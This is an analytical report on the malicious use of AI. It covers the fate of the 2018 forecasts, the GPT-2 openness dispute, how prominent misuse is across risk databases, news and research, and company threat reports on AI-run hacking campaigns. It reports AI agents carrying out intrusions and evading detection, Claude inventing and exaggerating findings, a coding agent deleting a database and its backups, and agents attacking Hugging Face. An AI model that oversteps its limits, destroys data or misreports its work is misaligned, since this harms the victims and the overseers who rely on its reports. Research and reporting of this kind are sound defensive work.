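Some of the warmest coverage came from organisations with a stake in the report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that co-published it, warned of "serious risks". Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had part-funded the work, Cussins (2018) praised the report in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*. She wrote that AI-enabled attacks "will outpace traditional cyberattacks", whereas Brundage and colleagues had made their predictions conditional on a lack of adequate defences.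 The University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm* referred to a "clear and present danger", although the report said that some of its scenarios might never happen.

Some of the press went further than the report. The World Economic Forum (2018) concentrated on bots and faked images, which were both in the report, and Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future* described new forms of crime and political disruption. But the full headline of Paste's *10 Harrowing Examples from a New Report* was about how AI "Will Take Over the World". The scenarios are about people using AI against other people, but as with Joy's essay, the idea of machines taking control made a better headline.

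### How the forecasts turned out

Many of the digital and political forecasts have come true, though often later than the five-year horizon might suggest.

| Expected in 2018 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| AI automates personalised phishing | Heiding and colleagues automated the whole process in 2024 and matched the click rate of human experts |
| AI hacking tools improve and may eventually outperform people | In 2025, Lin and colleagues' agent beat nine of ten professionals on a real network |
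| Fraudsters use synthetic voices and video to pose as other people | Criminals have used both, including in a faked video call that deceived an employee of the engineering firm Arup in 2024 |
| Realistic fake videos show state leaders saying things they never said | In 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's President Zelensky telling his troops to surrender, but it was crude and people quickly exposed it |
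| Terrorists turn commercial robots and autonomous vehicles into weapons | Drone attacks have spread, but the best-known uses of AI guidance are by armies, notably in Ukraine |

Some of these predictions were fairly safe. Security researchers had already built a system that wrote personalised phishing messages on Twitter, and criminals need little more than a working prototype. The prediction about hacking was bolder. The winning program in a 2016 automated hacking contest had done badly against human experts, and Brundage and colleagues thought it might be a long time before AI surpassed people.

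The report is hard to score overall because its forecasts came without probabilities. The five years also ended in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, and most of the well-documented cases came later. But the five-year limit applied to what would be technically plausible, and by that standard the report did well.

It also missed some things. Brundage and colleagues expected attackers to use a range of specialised tools and did not foresee a single chatbot that could help with nearly all of these tasks. They discussed biology only as a field with useful experience of dual-use research. They treated the face-swapped pornography that began to spread online in late 2017 as a sign that people would soon be unable to trust video, but said little about the harm to the women it depicted.

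### GPT-2 and the dispute over openness

A year later, OpenAI faced one of the report's questions, whether to publish work that could be misused. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a text in fairly convincing prose. OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing. Amodei, one of the researchers behind GPT-2, and Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy work, had both helped write the 2018 report. The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

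Some critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, especially after newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release. Others pointed out that secrecy would hinder academics who wanted to study the model or build detectors for its output, while well-funded wrongdoers could train their own models. OpenAI's defenders replied that the field needed to practise caution before a truly dangerous model arrived, and that a delay gave others time to prepare.

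The critics were at least right that secrecy would not last. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University released their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of computing. When OpenAI published the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This suggests the immediate danger was small, but it doesn't show whether the delay prevented any misuse. Few people had tools for detecting AI-written text, so some misuse may also have gone unnoticed.

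The episode had a lasting effect on how companies release models. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a far larger successor, only as an online service. This was close to the central access that Brundage and colleagues had described, and it let OpenAI monitor customers and close their accounts. It also let OpenAI charge for access, so commercial and safety motives are hard to separate.

### From neighbouring topic to standard category

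Even after GPT-2, some guides to AI safety left misuse out. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defined the field by the long-term risks of AGI. It took its five main topics from *Concrete Problems* and added others, such as containment and reliability, but not deliberate misuse. The definition was already widening, however. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts *Concrete Problems* with a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which included the wider setting in which people use AI, including the cyber threats that AI makes worse.

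In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues reported in a short paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that AI software for discovering medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules. They had prepared the work for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological arms control, and admitted that they had hardly thought about misuse in their years of drug research. Nobody made the molecules, but the debate now had an actual experiment to discuss, by people not known for raising alarms, and the paper became a standard example of dual use. It also drew attention to chemistry in a discussion that GPT-2 had focused on text.

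Two overviews in June 2023 put misuse on the same level as other large-scale risks. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", by Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, divided the subject into malicious use, competitive races, organisational failures and rogue AI. Malicious use, the first category, includes bioterrorism, AI agents released to do harm, mass persuasion, and the use of AI to concentrate power. The paper's proposals were more specific than those of 2018 and included restricted access to dangerous models and legal liability for developers.

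In "TASRA", the other overview, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sorted risks by who, if anyone, is accountable for the harm. In the first type, responsibility is so spread out that nobody is in charge of the outcome. In the next two, the developers are responsible, but the effects of their AI are bigger or worse than they expected. In the fourth, the developers know about the harm and carry on. The last two are weaponisation by criminals and by states. Separating these is useful because the police can arrest criminals but are often under the control of the state.

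Both overviews focused on very large harms, so they contained little about ordinary fraud, and both still relied heavily on invented stories. Their main contribution was to treat deliberate and accidental harm as parts of one subject, whereas Amodei and colleagues had treated them separately.

Governments adopted a similar view that November. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. It named "intentional misuse" alongside "unintended issues of control" as sources of substantial risk from the most capable AI models. It singled out computer security and biotechnology, and warned that these models could amplify disinformation. The declaration created no binding rules and did not mention state surveillance, which Brundage and colleagues had placed at the centre of political security.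 That omission may have made it easier for so many governments to agree. The summit also led to the series of scientific reviews that Bengio and colleagues now produce.

By 2025 misuse was an established category in the field. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment and accidents. It uses "accident" more narrowly than Amodei and colleagues did, for harm that nobody foresees, so the subject that took up almost all of *Concrete Problems* is divided between misalignment and accidents.

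### From scenarios to cases

Brundage and colleagues had no real attacks to analyse, and neither did OpenAI when it held back GPT-2. This began to change once companies ran powerful models as online services and could see some of what their customers did. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft described how five state-linked hacking groups had used AI, and OpenAI closed their accounts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published threat reports in 2025. In November of that year, Anthropic reported that AI agents had done most of the work in the espionage campaign that used its Claude models.

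From around 2025, such cases began to replace scenarios as the main material for discussions of computer crime, fraud and propaganda. They are better evidence of what people do with AI, but they are incomplete, because companies choose which cases to publish and cannot see what people do with open-weight models. Scenarios can cover those hidden uses but cannot show how common they are. Biological weapons are the main exception, because researchers have so few real cases to study that the debate still relies mostly on tests and experiments.

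## Is misuse really the most widely discussed AI risk?

Published counts only partly support misuse's reputation as the most discussed AI risk. Misuse comes first in databases of AI incidents and dominates the safety plans of AI companies. In general lists of AI risks and in news coverage overall, it ranks between second and fourth, behind subjects such as lost jobs and unreliable systems. Nobody has counted the whole discussion at once.

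### Lists of AI risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts every risk listed in a collection of published AI risk classifications into seven domains. The domain "malicious actors and misuse" covers disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons, and fraud and other schemes against individuals. In the first version, from August 2024, 68% of the 43 documents included mentioned misuse. More of them mentioned the failures and limits of AI systems (76%), socioeconomic and environmental harm (73%), and discrimination and toxic content (71%).

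By April 2025 the database had grown to 65 documents and 1,612 risks, and misuse had moved up to third place.

| Domain | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 76% | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 75% | 26% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 71% | 16% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 15% |
| Privacy and security | 68% | 12% |
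| Human-computer interaction | 49% | 7% |
| Misinformation | 46% | 4% |

The top five domains are within eight percentage points of each other, or about five documents, so adding a few documents could change their order. The gap is wider when measured by share of risks, because documents that discuss system safety tend to divide it into many items.

The latest version of *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Patterns*, covers 74 documents. System safety and socioeconomic harm are the domains that appear in more than 75% of them. Deliberate harm does not stand out either, since the team classified 35% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and could not tell for the rest.

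A document counts once in these figures, whether misuse takes up one line or half its pages. The team also left out documents about a single type of risk, so a report entirely about misuse or entirely about bias would not appear. The repository therefore shows how often people include misuse in a general list of risks. Most do, but slightly more include economic harm.

### News coverage and polls

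Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, applied the same seven domains to English-language articles published by news outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise the harms in each article and assign each harm to a domain. The model's choices closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300 harms. Of the 12,385 articles that described harm from AI, more mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm than any other domain, and misuse came second.

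The order differed between countries, however.

| Country | Articles mentioning misuse | Articles mentioning socioeconomic or environmental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 38.6% | 34.5% |
| United Kingdom | 38.0% | 36.8% |
| Israel | 34.9% | 25.1% |
| India | 34.5% | 28.9% |
| South Africa | 32.5% | 44.6% |
| United States | 31.1% | 37.3% |

Misuse led in four of the six countries, though only narrowly in the United Kingdom. American outlets supplied nearly two-thirds of the articles, so they weigh heavily in the overall ranking. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve fewer than a fifth of the articles they had identified, mainly because of paywalls and dead links.

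Newspapers and AI researchers don't always mean the same thing by misuse. In the United States, right-leaning outlets mentioned it most, in 43.1% of their articles. Some of these accused the government of using AI to promote left-wing views or remove conservative ones from the internet. Left-leaning outlets came second, at 36.2%, and wrote about AI spreading far-right propaganda and baseless claims of voter fraud. Very few of their articles mentioned terrorists seeking advice on biological weapons, a leading concern in the AI safety literature.

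The same three researchers used different categories in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers 16,312 articles from 27 countries over the same period. They started from a classification based on government and company policies and added categories as they read. Misuse is not one of them, and its parts are scattered:

- **Societal risks** (50.6% of articles) include deliberate deception and manipulation (18.5%), but also economic harm (25.3%).
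- **Legal and rights-related risks** (32.9%) include criminals who clone voices, but also biased decisions and breach of copyright.
- **Content safety risks** (8.3%) include fake nude images and chatbots that give information about weapons.
- **Existential risks** (7.2%) include cyber conflict, but also machines that turn against humanity.

These figures can't be added up to give a total for misuse, because one article can fall into several categories. GPT-4o also did much worse with this scheme, and the researchers dropped the categories it handled badly. But economic harm again came ahead of the largest identifiable form of misuse, which fits the six-country result.

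Opinion polls measure worry rather than discussion, and the pollster decides which worries to ask about. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% of American adults worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, and 71% worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Misuse was slightly ahead, but respondents could express both worries, and the question about political chaos did not cover other kinds of misuse, such as fraud.

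### Laws, company frameworks and research papers

Researchers at MIT and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, studied what laws and other governance documents cover. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare more than 950 documents with the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository's seven domains. The three most common subjects were governance failures, weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them, and a lack of transparency. None of the three misuse subdomains was among them.

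The researchers call these findings preliminary. They chose the model after comparing five candidates with human reviewers on only six documents. Governance failure's first-place ranking is unsurprising, since documents that set out rules usually discuss weak or missing rules. An update, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), extended the work to more than 1,000 documents.

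Misuse is much more prominent in frontier safety frameworks, which are AI developers' plans for strengthening protections when models have dangerous capabilities. Silva (2026) finds in *Whose Safety?* that these frameworks converge on three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control. The first two are mainly forms of misuse. Most frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, although 70% of the documents in the MIT repository mention it along with toxic content. Silva names two exceptions, the frameworks of the chip company NVIDIA and the AI developer Cohere.

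Silva mainly studies research papers, where misuse is harder to find. Silva used language models to search the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers, published from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, and identified 2,182 that were mainly about AI safety, defined to include both misuse and misalignment. The largest subfield was interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, with 761 papers. Red-teaming had 422 and alignment training 398. There were 124 papers on safeguards, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities and only one on biological risk.

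The scheme has no class for misuse itself. Red-teaming comes closest, because researchers who attack a model are often trying to obtain the same harmful output that a criminal would want. Together, red-teaming, safeguards, dangerous capabilities and biological risk account for 558 papers, about a quarter of the total and fewer than interpretability alone. This is a rough estimate, because some red-teaming has nothing to do with misuse and some alignment training teaches models to refuse criminals. Silva also counted some relevant subjects as AI ethics, including misinformation (187 papers) and surveillance and policing (27). The two largest subjects across both fields were privacy (949 papers) and fairness in how AI systems allocate things such as loans (883).

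Silva's count included no conferences that specialise in computer security, where much of the research on hacking appears, so it probably understates academic interest in misuse.

An older review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), gives a similar result. It sorted 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers, collected up to November 2023, into eight types of risk. The largest type was noisy or unusual data that causes a model to make errors. Only one type, attacks on AI systems, clearly involved malice, and no type was about people using AI to harm others. This may be partly because the search looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align".

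### Incident records

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of cases in which AI reportedly caused harm or nearly did. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort these cases into the repository's seven domains. Misuse accounts for 35% of all recorded incidents, compared with 22% for system safety, and for 57% of the 2025 incidents.

Of 426 incidents of misuse, 329 (77%) fell into the subdomain of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Not all of these are fraud in the ordinary sense, because Slattery and colleagues also put humiliating or sexual images of real people in this subdomain. The subdomain's share of all incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. In the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reported that incidents of malicious use had increased eightfold since 2022,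 while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025.

These figures measure press coverage as well as harm, because a case enters the database only after somebody reports it, and most of the reports are news articles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, builds its own incident monitor from the news. It notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so some of the growth in recorded incidents may come from journalists writing more about AI in general.

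Some harms are also much easier to record than others. A scam has a victim, a date and a sum of money, such as the $13,000 that criminals demanded from a man in Washington state, using what seemed to be an AI copy of his daughter's voice. A job applicant may never learn that software rejected her, and the slow loss of work in an occupation doesn't happen on a particular day. Of the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026, Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 27 scams and only 5 incidents that concerned jobs, prices or the profiling of customers and workers. Yet economic harm came ahead of misuse in the news studies. Misuse seems to lead in incident records at least partly because each entry must be a distinct event.

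The editors' choices also affect the totals. Atherton, who edits these summaries, noticed reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo and then searched for older cases from the same country, so 14 of the 25 political influence operations in that batch concern Kosovo. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Atherton had also been searching news sources across the Balkans for the previous batch, from February to April, in which scams were again the largest group, with 22 of 109 incidents.

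The number of incidents is also a poor measure of harm, because each entry counts as one incident whatever its scale. The summer batch includes an investment scam spread over 15,500 internet domains, and another in which scammers used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to extract a vet's fee from a couple in Florida.

Finally, the labels are machine-generated. A different automatic classification, on the AI Incident Database's own website, also ranks misuse first, but by a much smaller margin, with 283 incidents against 261 for system safety and 219 for discrimination. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two expert reviewers. Most models matched the agreed labels for the seven domains about as often as the two experts matched each other. But the test used only ten incidents, and the team plans to run a larger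 one and reclassify the whole database. The team advises readers to treat the trends as indicative.

### How the definition changes the ranking

The MIT repository separates misuse from some closely related risks. It puts attacks on AI systems and violations of privacy under privacy and security, and misinformation in its own domain. The table shows how the April 2025 figures change if some of these risks count as misuse. Each figure is a share of all the risks in the database, and socioeconomic harm stays at 19%.

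| What counts as misuse | Misuse | System safety | Rank of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repository's own definition | 16% | 26% | Third |
| The above and attacks on AI systems | 23% | 26% | Second |
| The above and privacy violations | 28% | 26% | First |
| The above and misinformation | 32% | 26% | First |

The case for including attacks on AI systems is good, since Bengio and colleagues treat them as malicious use. The case for including privacy violations is weaker, because that category covers systems that leak personal data by accident. Misinformation should stay out, because the repository uses the word for false information that AI produces inadvertently and already counts deliberate disinformation as misuse. A reasonable definition therefore puts misuse second, or close to first if many of the privacy violations are deliberate.

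The ranking also depends on which risks misuse is compared with. If people who call it the most discussed risk are comparing it only with misalignment, the claim holds up fairly well. In the April 2025 repository, 48% of documents mentioned AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, while 57% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which is only one of the three subdomains of misuse. The pattern is similar in the news studies, where 18.5% of articles covered deception and manipulation and 7.2% covered existential risks of every kind. Research conferences are the main exception, because much of their safety work concerns how models function and how to train them.

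### Did the alarm of autumn 2026 shift attention?

Public alarm about losing control of AI grew in autumn 2026, a few months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It is too early to measure how this alarm has affected attention to misuse. The news data end in October 2024, and Silva's papers end in 2025. Atherton's latest grouping leaves out several agent incidents from the end of July because the database had not yet processed them.

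There were earlier signs of a shift. In the roundup for February to April 2026, Atherton remarked on a "pronounced cluster" of incidents involving agents. In one, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's database and its backups. The cluster was still small, with 7 such failures compared with 22 scams.

A roughly comparable wave of alarm came in May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both news studies include that period, yet existential risks appeared in only 7.2% of the larger study's articles. But an average over almost three years could hide a few weeks when the subject dominated the news.

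The alarm of 2026 may last longer because it followed real events, whereas the 2023 statement was a prediction. But it did not necessarily draw attention away from misuse. An agent that breaks into another company's systems on its own also shows what a criminal might do with a similar one, so the same story can raise interest in both risks.

### Why misuse attracts attention

The claim may appeal to people partly because the texts that discuss misuse more than any other risk are prominent. Someone who follows AI through company safety plans and news of the latest scams will see misuse constantly, and may not notice how much of the other coverage is about jobs. This is only a plausible guess, and researchers have offered other explanations for why some risks get more attention.

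Allaham and colleagues conclude from their six-country study that news organisations favour tangible effects on society, while researchers pay more attention to technical failures. Fraud is a tangible harm, and it also supplies local stories because scammers use the faces of people their victims know. Atherton lists fake advertisements that used a doctor in Albania, a cardiologist in Kosovo and the footballer Luka Modrić in Croatia. However, the data don't show why editors chose the stories they covered.

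Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that presenting AI safety as a matter of human extinction creates resistance among people who doubt the predictions, though they reviewed research papers and did not test how sceptics react. They do not extend the argument to misuse, but misuse plausibly avoids this resistance, because someone who thinks AI will never have goals of its own can still accept that people will use it for fraud. This could help explain why misuse gets more attention than misalignment. It cannot explain why misuse would get more attention than bias or job losses, since people can accept those risks without believing that AI will have goals.

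Recent events seem to influence which risks experts discuss. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of an international meeting that May, lists the growth of misuse among the developments behind its updated priorities. But self-driving cars have injured people and facial recognition has led to wrongful arrests, so misuse is not the only AI risk with actual cases.

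Misuse may attract attention partly because the law can punish the people responsible, though this link is plausible but untested. Critch and Russell based their 2023 classification on accountability, and responsibility is clearest in crime. An arrest or a trial also gives journalists an official record to report. The 2026 incident batches include several prosecutions over AI-generated sexual images, two of them under a recent American law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In governance documents, existing laws may instead reduce the attention misuse gets. Fraud is illegal with or without AI, so lawmakers drafting a new AI law have less need to mention it. That might be one reason why misuse did not reach the top three subjects in the mapping by MIT and CSET.

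In their 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues cite a concern among researchers that companies prefer to assess risks that are relatively easy to address. Silva goes further, arguing that company frameworks determine which tests get built, and that those tests then influence which research gets funded and published. Sending a model a thousand dangerous requests and counting the refusals is fairly simple, and 94% of the safety papers in Silva's sample rely on some kind of automated measurement. The large number of red-teaming papers fits this argument. But only one paper covers biological risk, which is hard to square with the argument because that danger appears throughout the company frameworks and developers already test for it. Researchers may publish such work in biology journals, or keep it private because the details are dangerous.

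## What has AI changed in computer crime and espionage?

AI has made break-ins faster, let small groups attack many organisations at once, and automated much of the work hackers used to do by hand. Several companies have published good evidence of this. The evidence on how much extra damage AI has caused is much weaker, partly because many of the published cases come from the companies whose models the attackers used.

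### What a threat report can show

A threat report usually begins when an automated filter or an investigator notices a suspicious account. Staff examine what the customer asked the model to do, and the company closes the account. Investigators then compare the customer's targets, language and habits with those of known groups to work out who the customer might be. The company warns the authorities and other firms, and publishes some of the cases.

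AI companies' threat reports draw on records of the attacker's own instructions, which police and victims seldom have. But a company sees only what happens on its own service. A hacker may use other models or do part of the work by hand, and the company may never learn what became of the stolen data. Outsiders can rarely check a report, because the records contain private information and companies seldom name the victims. A company also has a reason to play down misuse, which is embarrassing, and a reason to publicize it, because a report advertises a powerful model and a watchful security team.

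Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases include hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means training a rival model on Claude's output without permission. Distillation harms Anthropic's business more obviously than it harms the public. Anthropic warns that these are the most notable and novel cases it has found and "aren't typical misuse", so they can't show how common such operations are. Only one distillation case involved the company's most capable models.

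Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth (roughly, how far an attacker gets into each target). Nobody can rerun a real attack without the AI, so the baseline is the investigators' judgement. In one case, an intruder using AI went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Criminals were already quick. The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2024 they took 48 minutes on average to get from the first computer they entered to a second. The two figures measure different things, so working out how much time AI saved would require a comparison with similar break-ins by people working without it.

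### From adviser to operator

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that state-linked hackers were using AI mostly for help with research, translation and code. In the most striking cases since then, AI agents have carried out much of the attack.

Anthropic reported an early example in August 2025. A single criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and extorted them by threatening to publish it. Claude helped to break in, chose which data to take, and analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic did not quantify AI's share of the work or publicly identify the criminal.

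Three months later, Anthropic reported the espionage campaign by a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* lists the targets as large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic, AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and people made only a handful of important decisions in each operation. If that work would otherwise have taken 80 to 90% of the group's time, even an infinitely fast AI could have made the campaign only 5 to 10 times faster. Claude also exaggerated some findings and invented others, so people had to check them.

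Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Anthropic had "high confidence" in its attribution to China but published no evidence that outsiders could test. A consultant quoted by The Stack complained that the company had given defenders no technical traces to look for in their networks, and rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Experts cited in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought Anthropic had played down the human role, and that the case confirmed what professionals already knew, that AI speeds up attacks. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* covers doubts about whether the automation was unprecedented. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of scaring people so that governments would restrict open models, which Meta released. Anthropic first reported that the attack made thousands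 of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second.

Anthropic's later publications address some of these complaints. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, the Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) agree that the group's range of techniques was ordinary. It used 30, fewer than several hackers whom Anthropic rated low-risk. They say the campaign stood out because the group had an AI agent link the techniques into one operation and decide what to do next. The September 2026 report also lists technical traces for several of its cases, as the critics had wanted in 2025. Outsiders still have to take the attribution to China on trust.

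There is more outside evidence for the main state-linked case of September 2026. Anthropic describes a group with at least one Russian-speaking member that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies and military drone makers. The group stole a drone company's complete machine-vision software kit, email from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority.

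AI helped at every stage of that campaign, though Anthropic gives no percentage. People chose the targets and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the automated routines. When security products began to recognise the group's software, AI agents prepared a replacement, so detection disrupted the group less than it used to. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had separately described one of the group's methods in July.

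The most automated criminal case involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to release it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It then collected more than 2,100 sets of login credentials from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Other affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic links the affiliates to one another by their similar methods and aims, but only suspects that they are linked to ShinyHunters.

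Some of these cases are exaggerated when they are retold. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* mentions two Chinese undergraduates who ran an automated search for software flaws and found more than a dozen potential new ones in a month. In Anthropic's account, the two students were part of a larger team that targeted about fifty organisations. Both were studying computing and communications, and one had been an intern at a security company, so the case is weak evidence of what novices can do. A better example of what one person can do is a politically motivated, French-speaking hacker who worked alone and got into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, many of them linked to European politics.

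Anthropic cautions that people still chose most targets, reviewed what the AI had found and decided how to make money from it. None of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique, and in several of the most serious ones a person directed every step. In the break-even formula, AI lowered the cost per target (m) and left the gain per victim (V) largely unchanged.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

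Guru, Moix and Klein analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which gives a better picture of what most malicious users do than individual cases can. Anthropic banned more accounts than these, but the analysis included only those with enough detail to classify the techniques involved. The sample therefore probably overrepresents busy users compared with those who asked a question or two before Anthropic stopped them.

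They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional computer security formulas multiply the components instead. Suppose someone has used Claude to build working malicious software but has no known victims. If the impact counts as zero, multiplying gives a total risk of zero, while adding still gives a score above zero. The score shows how much attention a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

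The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Most accounts scored low in the first period and medium in the second, so the share of high-risk accounts rose by less than 23 percentage points. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the change. Improvements in Claude might also explain some of it, because the score includes how much the model helped, which could rise even if users were no more malicious.

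Most of the misuse was less dramatic than the published cases. Of the 832 account holders, about 69% used Claude to develop hacking tools, mostly malicious software, and only 54 (6.5%) used it to spread through a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole group. Such use seems to be growing, but people still used AI mainly to prepare for attacks.

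The study gives some support to the idea that AI narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled hackers. A person's technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their risk score, with a correlation of 0.28 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the sample includes only people Anthropic caught. If the most skilled hackers are better at avoiding detection, skill may matter more than the study suggests.

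### Where the companies disagree

Google's evidence of AI misuse differs from Anthropic's. Besides monitoring its own Gemini models, Google owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the victims. Google can therefore find AI-assisted attacks from the damage they cause, even when the attacker used another company's model.

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described "productivity gains" for hackers. In May, the group wrote of "industrial-scale" use, and its two autumn reports went further.

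The main case in Google's September report is the theft of thousands of login credentials in under six hours. Riley (2026), in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up AI agents that searched for credentials and fixed their own technical problems without an operator. In the same report, Google described an alleged Chinese espionage group that tried to build an automated attack system with Gemini. The group never finished it, and Google shut down the accounts and other assets involved.

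In November, Google reported what it believed was the first attack that AI had run from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the system attacked flaws for which software makers had only just published fixes. The targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. Google found victims' data on the attackers' server, which is firmer evidence of harm than a record of requests to a chatbot. The attribution is weaker, since it rests on Russian-language comments in the code, and Google did not name a group or a state. The attack left many traces, so its makers seem to have put speed ahead of stealth.

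The companies' findings over the past year look like this:

| Published | Company | What attackers used AI for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Speeding up old methods, without gaining new offensive abilities |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | 80 to 90% of the tactical work in one espionage campaign |
| February 2026 | Google | Faster research on targets, deception and writing of malicious software |
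| September 2026 | Google | Most steps of a six-hour theft, but no fully autonomous attacks |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Some operations that ran for hours or days with little human input |
| November 2026 | Google | Every stage of an intrusion |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each company chose to describe. OpenAI in October 2025 and Google in February 2026 summarised the behaviour of many attackers, while Anthropic reported its most extreme case, so all three accounts could be accurate.

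The two September reports are harder to reconcile, since Anthropic described autonomous operations in the same month that Google said it had seen none. Whether they conflict depends on what Google meant, and press accounts differ. Riley applies Google's statement to fully autonomous attacks in general. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, applies it only to automated attacks through "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. If Mitchell's account is right, the reports conflict little, because most of Anthropic's cases relied on stolen credentials and known flaws. Google's November case would also fit that account if vendors had just fixed the flaws involved.

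The companies also mean different things by autonomy. Anthropic counts choosing targets and using the proceeds as part of an operation, and found people doing both. Google's claim in November was only about the intrusion. Somebody still built and started the system that carried it out, so "no human in the loop" is a narrower claim than the headline might suggest.

### What governments and crime figures add

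Government bodies have less commercial interest in the answer. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective and more frequent, but that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. Google's November case came slightly before that date, but it does not clearly refute the forecast, because an attack on websites that had not installed a recent fix may not count as advanced.

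The British government also runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what models can do. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete alone with a given reliability, counted in the hours a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for a reliability of 80%. In a year, time horizons would become about 2.8 times as long at the slower rate and about 6 times as long at the faster rate.

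Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than even the faster trend. They succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the set, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so the test can no longer measure their limit. These results support the companies' claims about what AI can do, but they don't show how often criminals use that ability.

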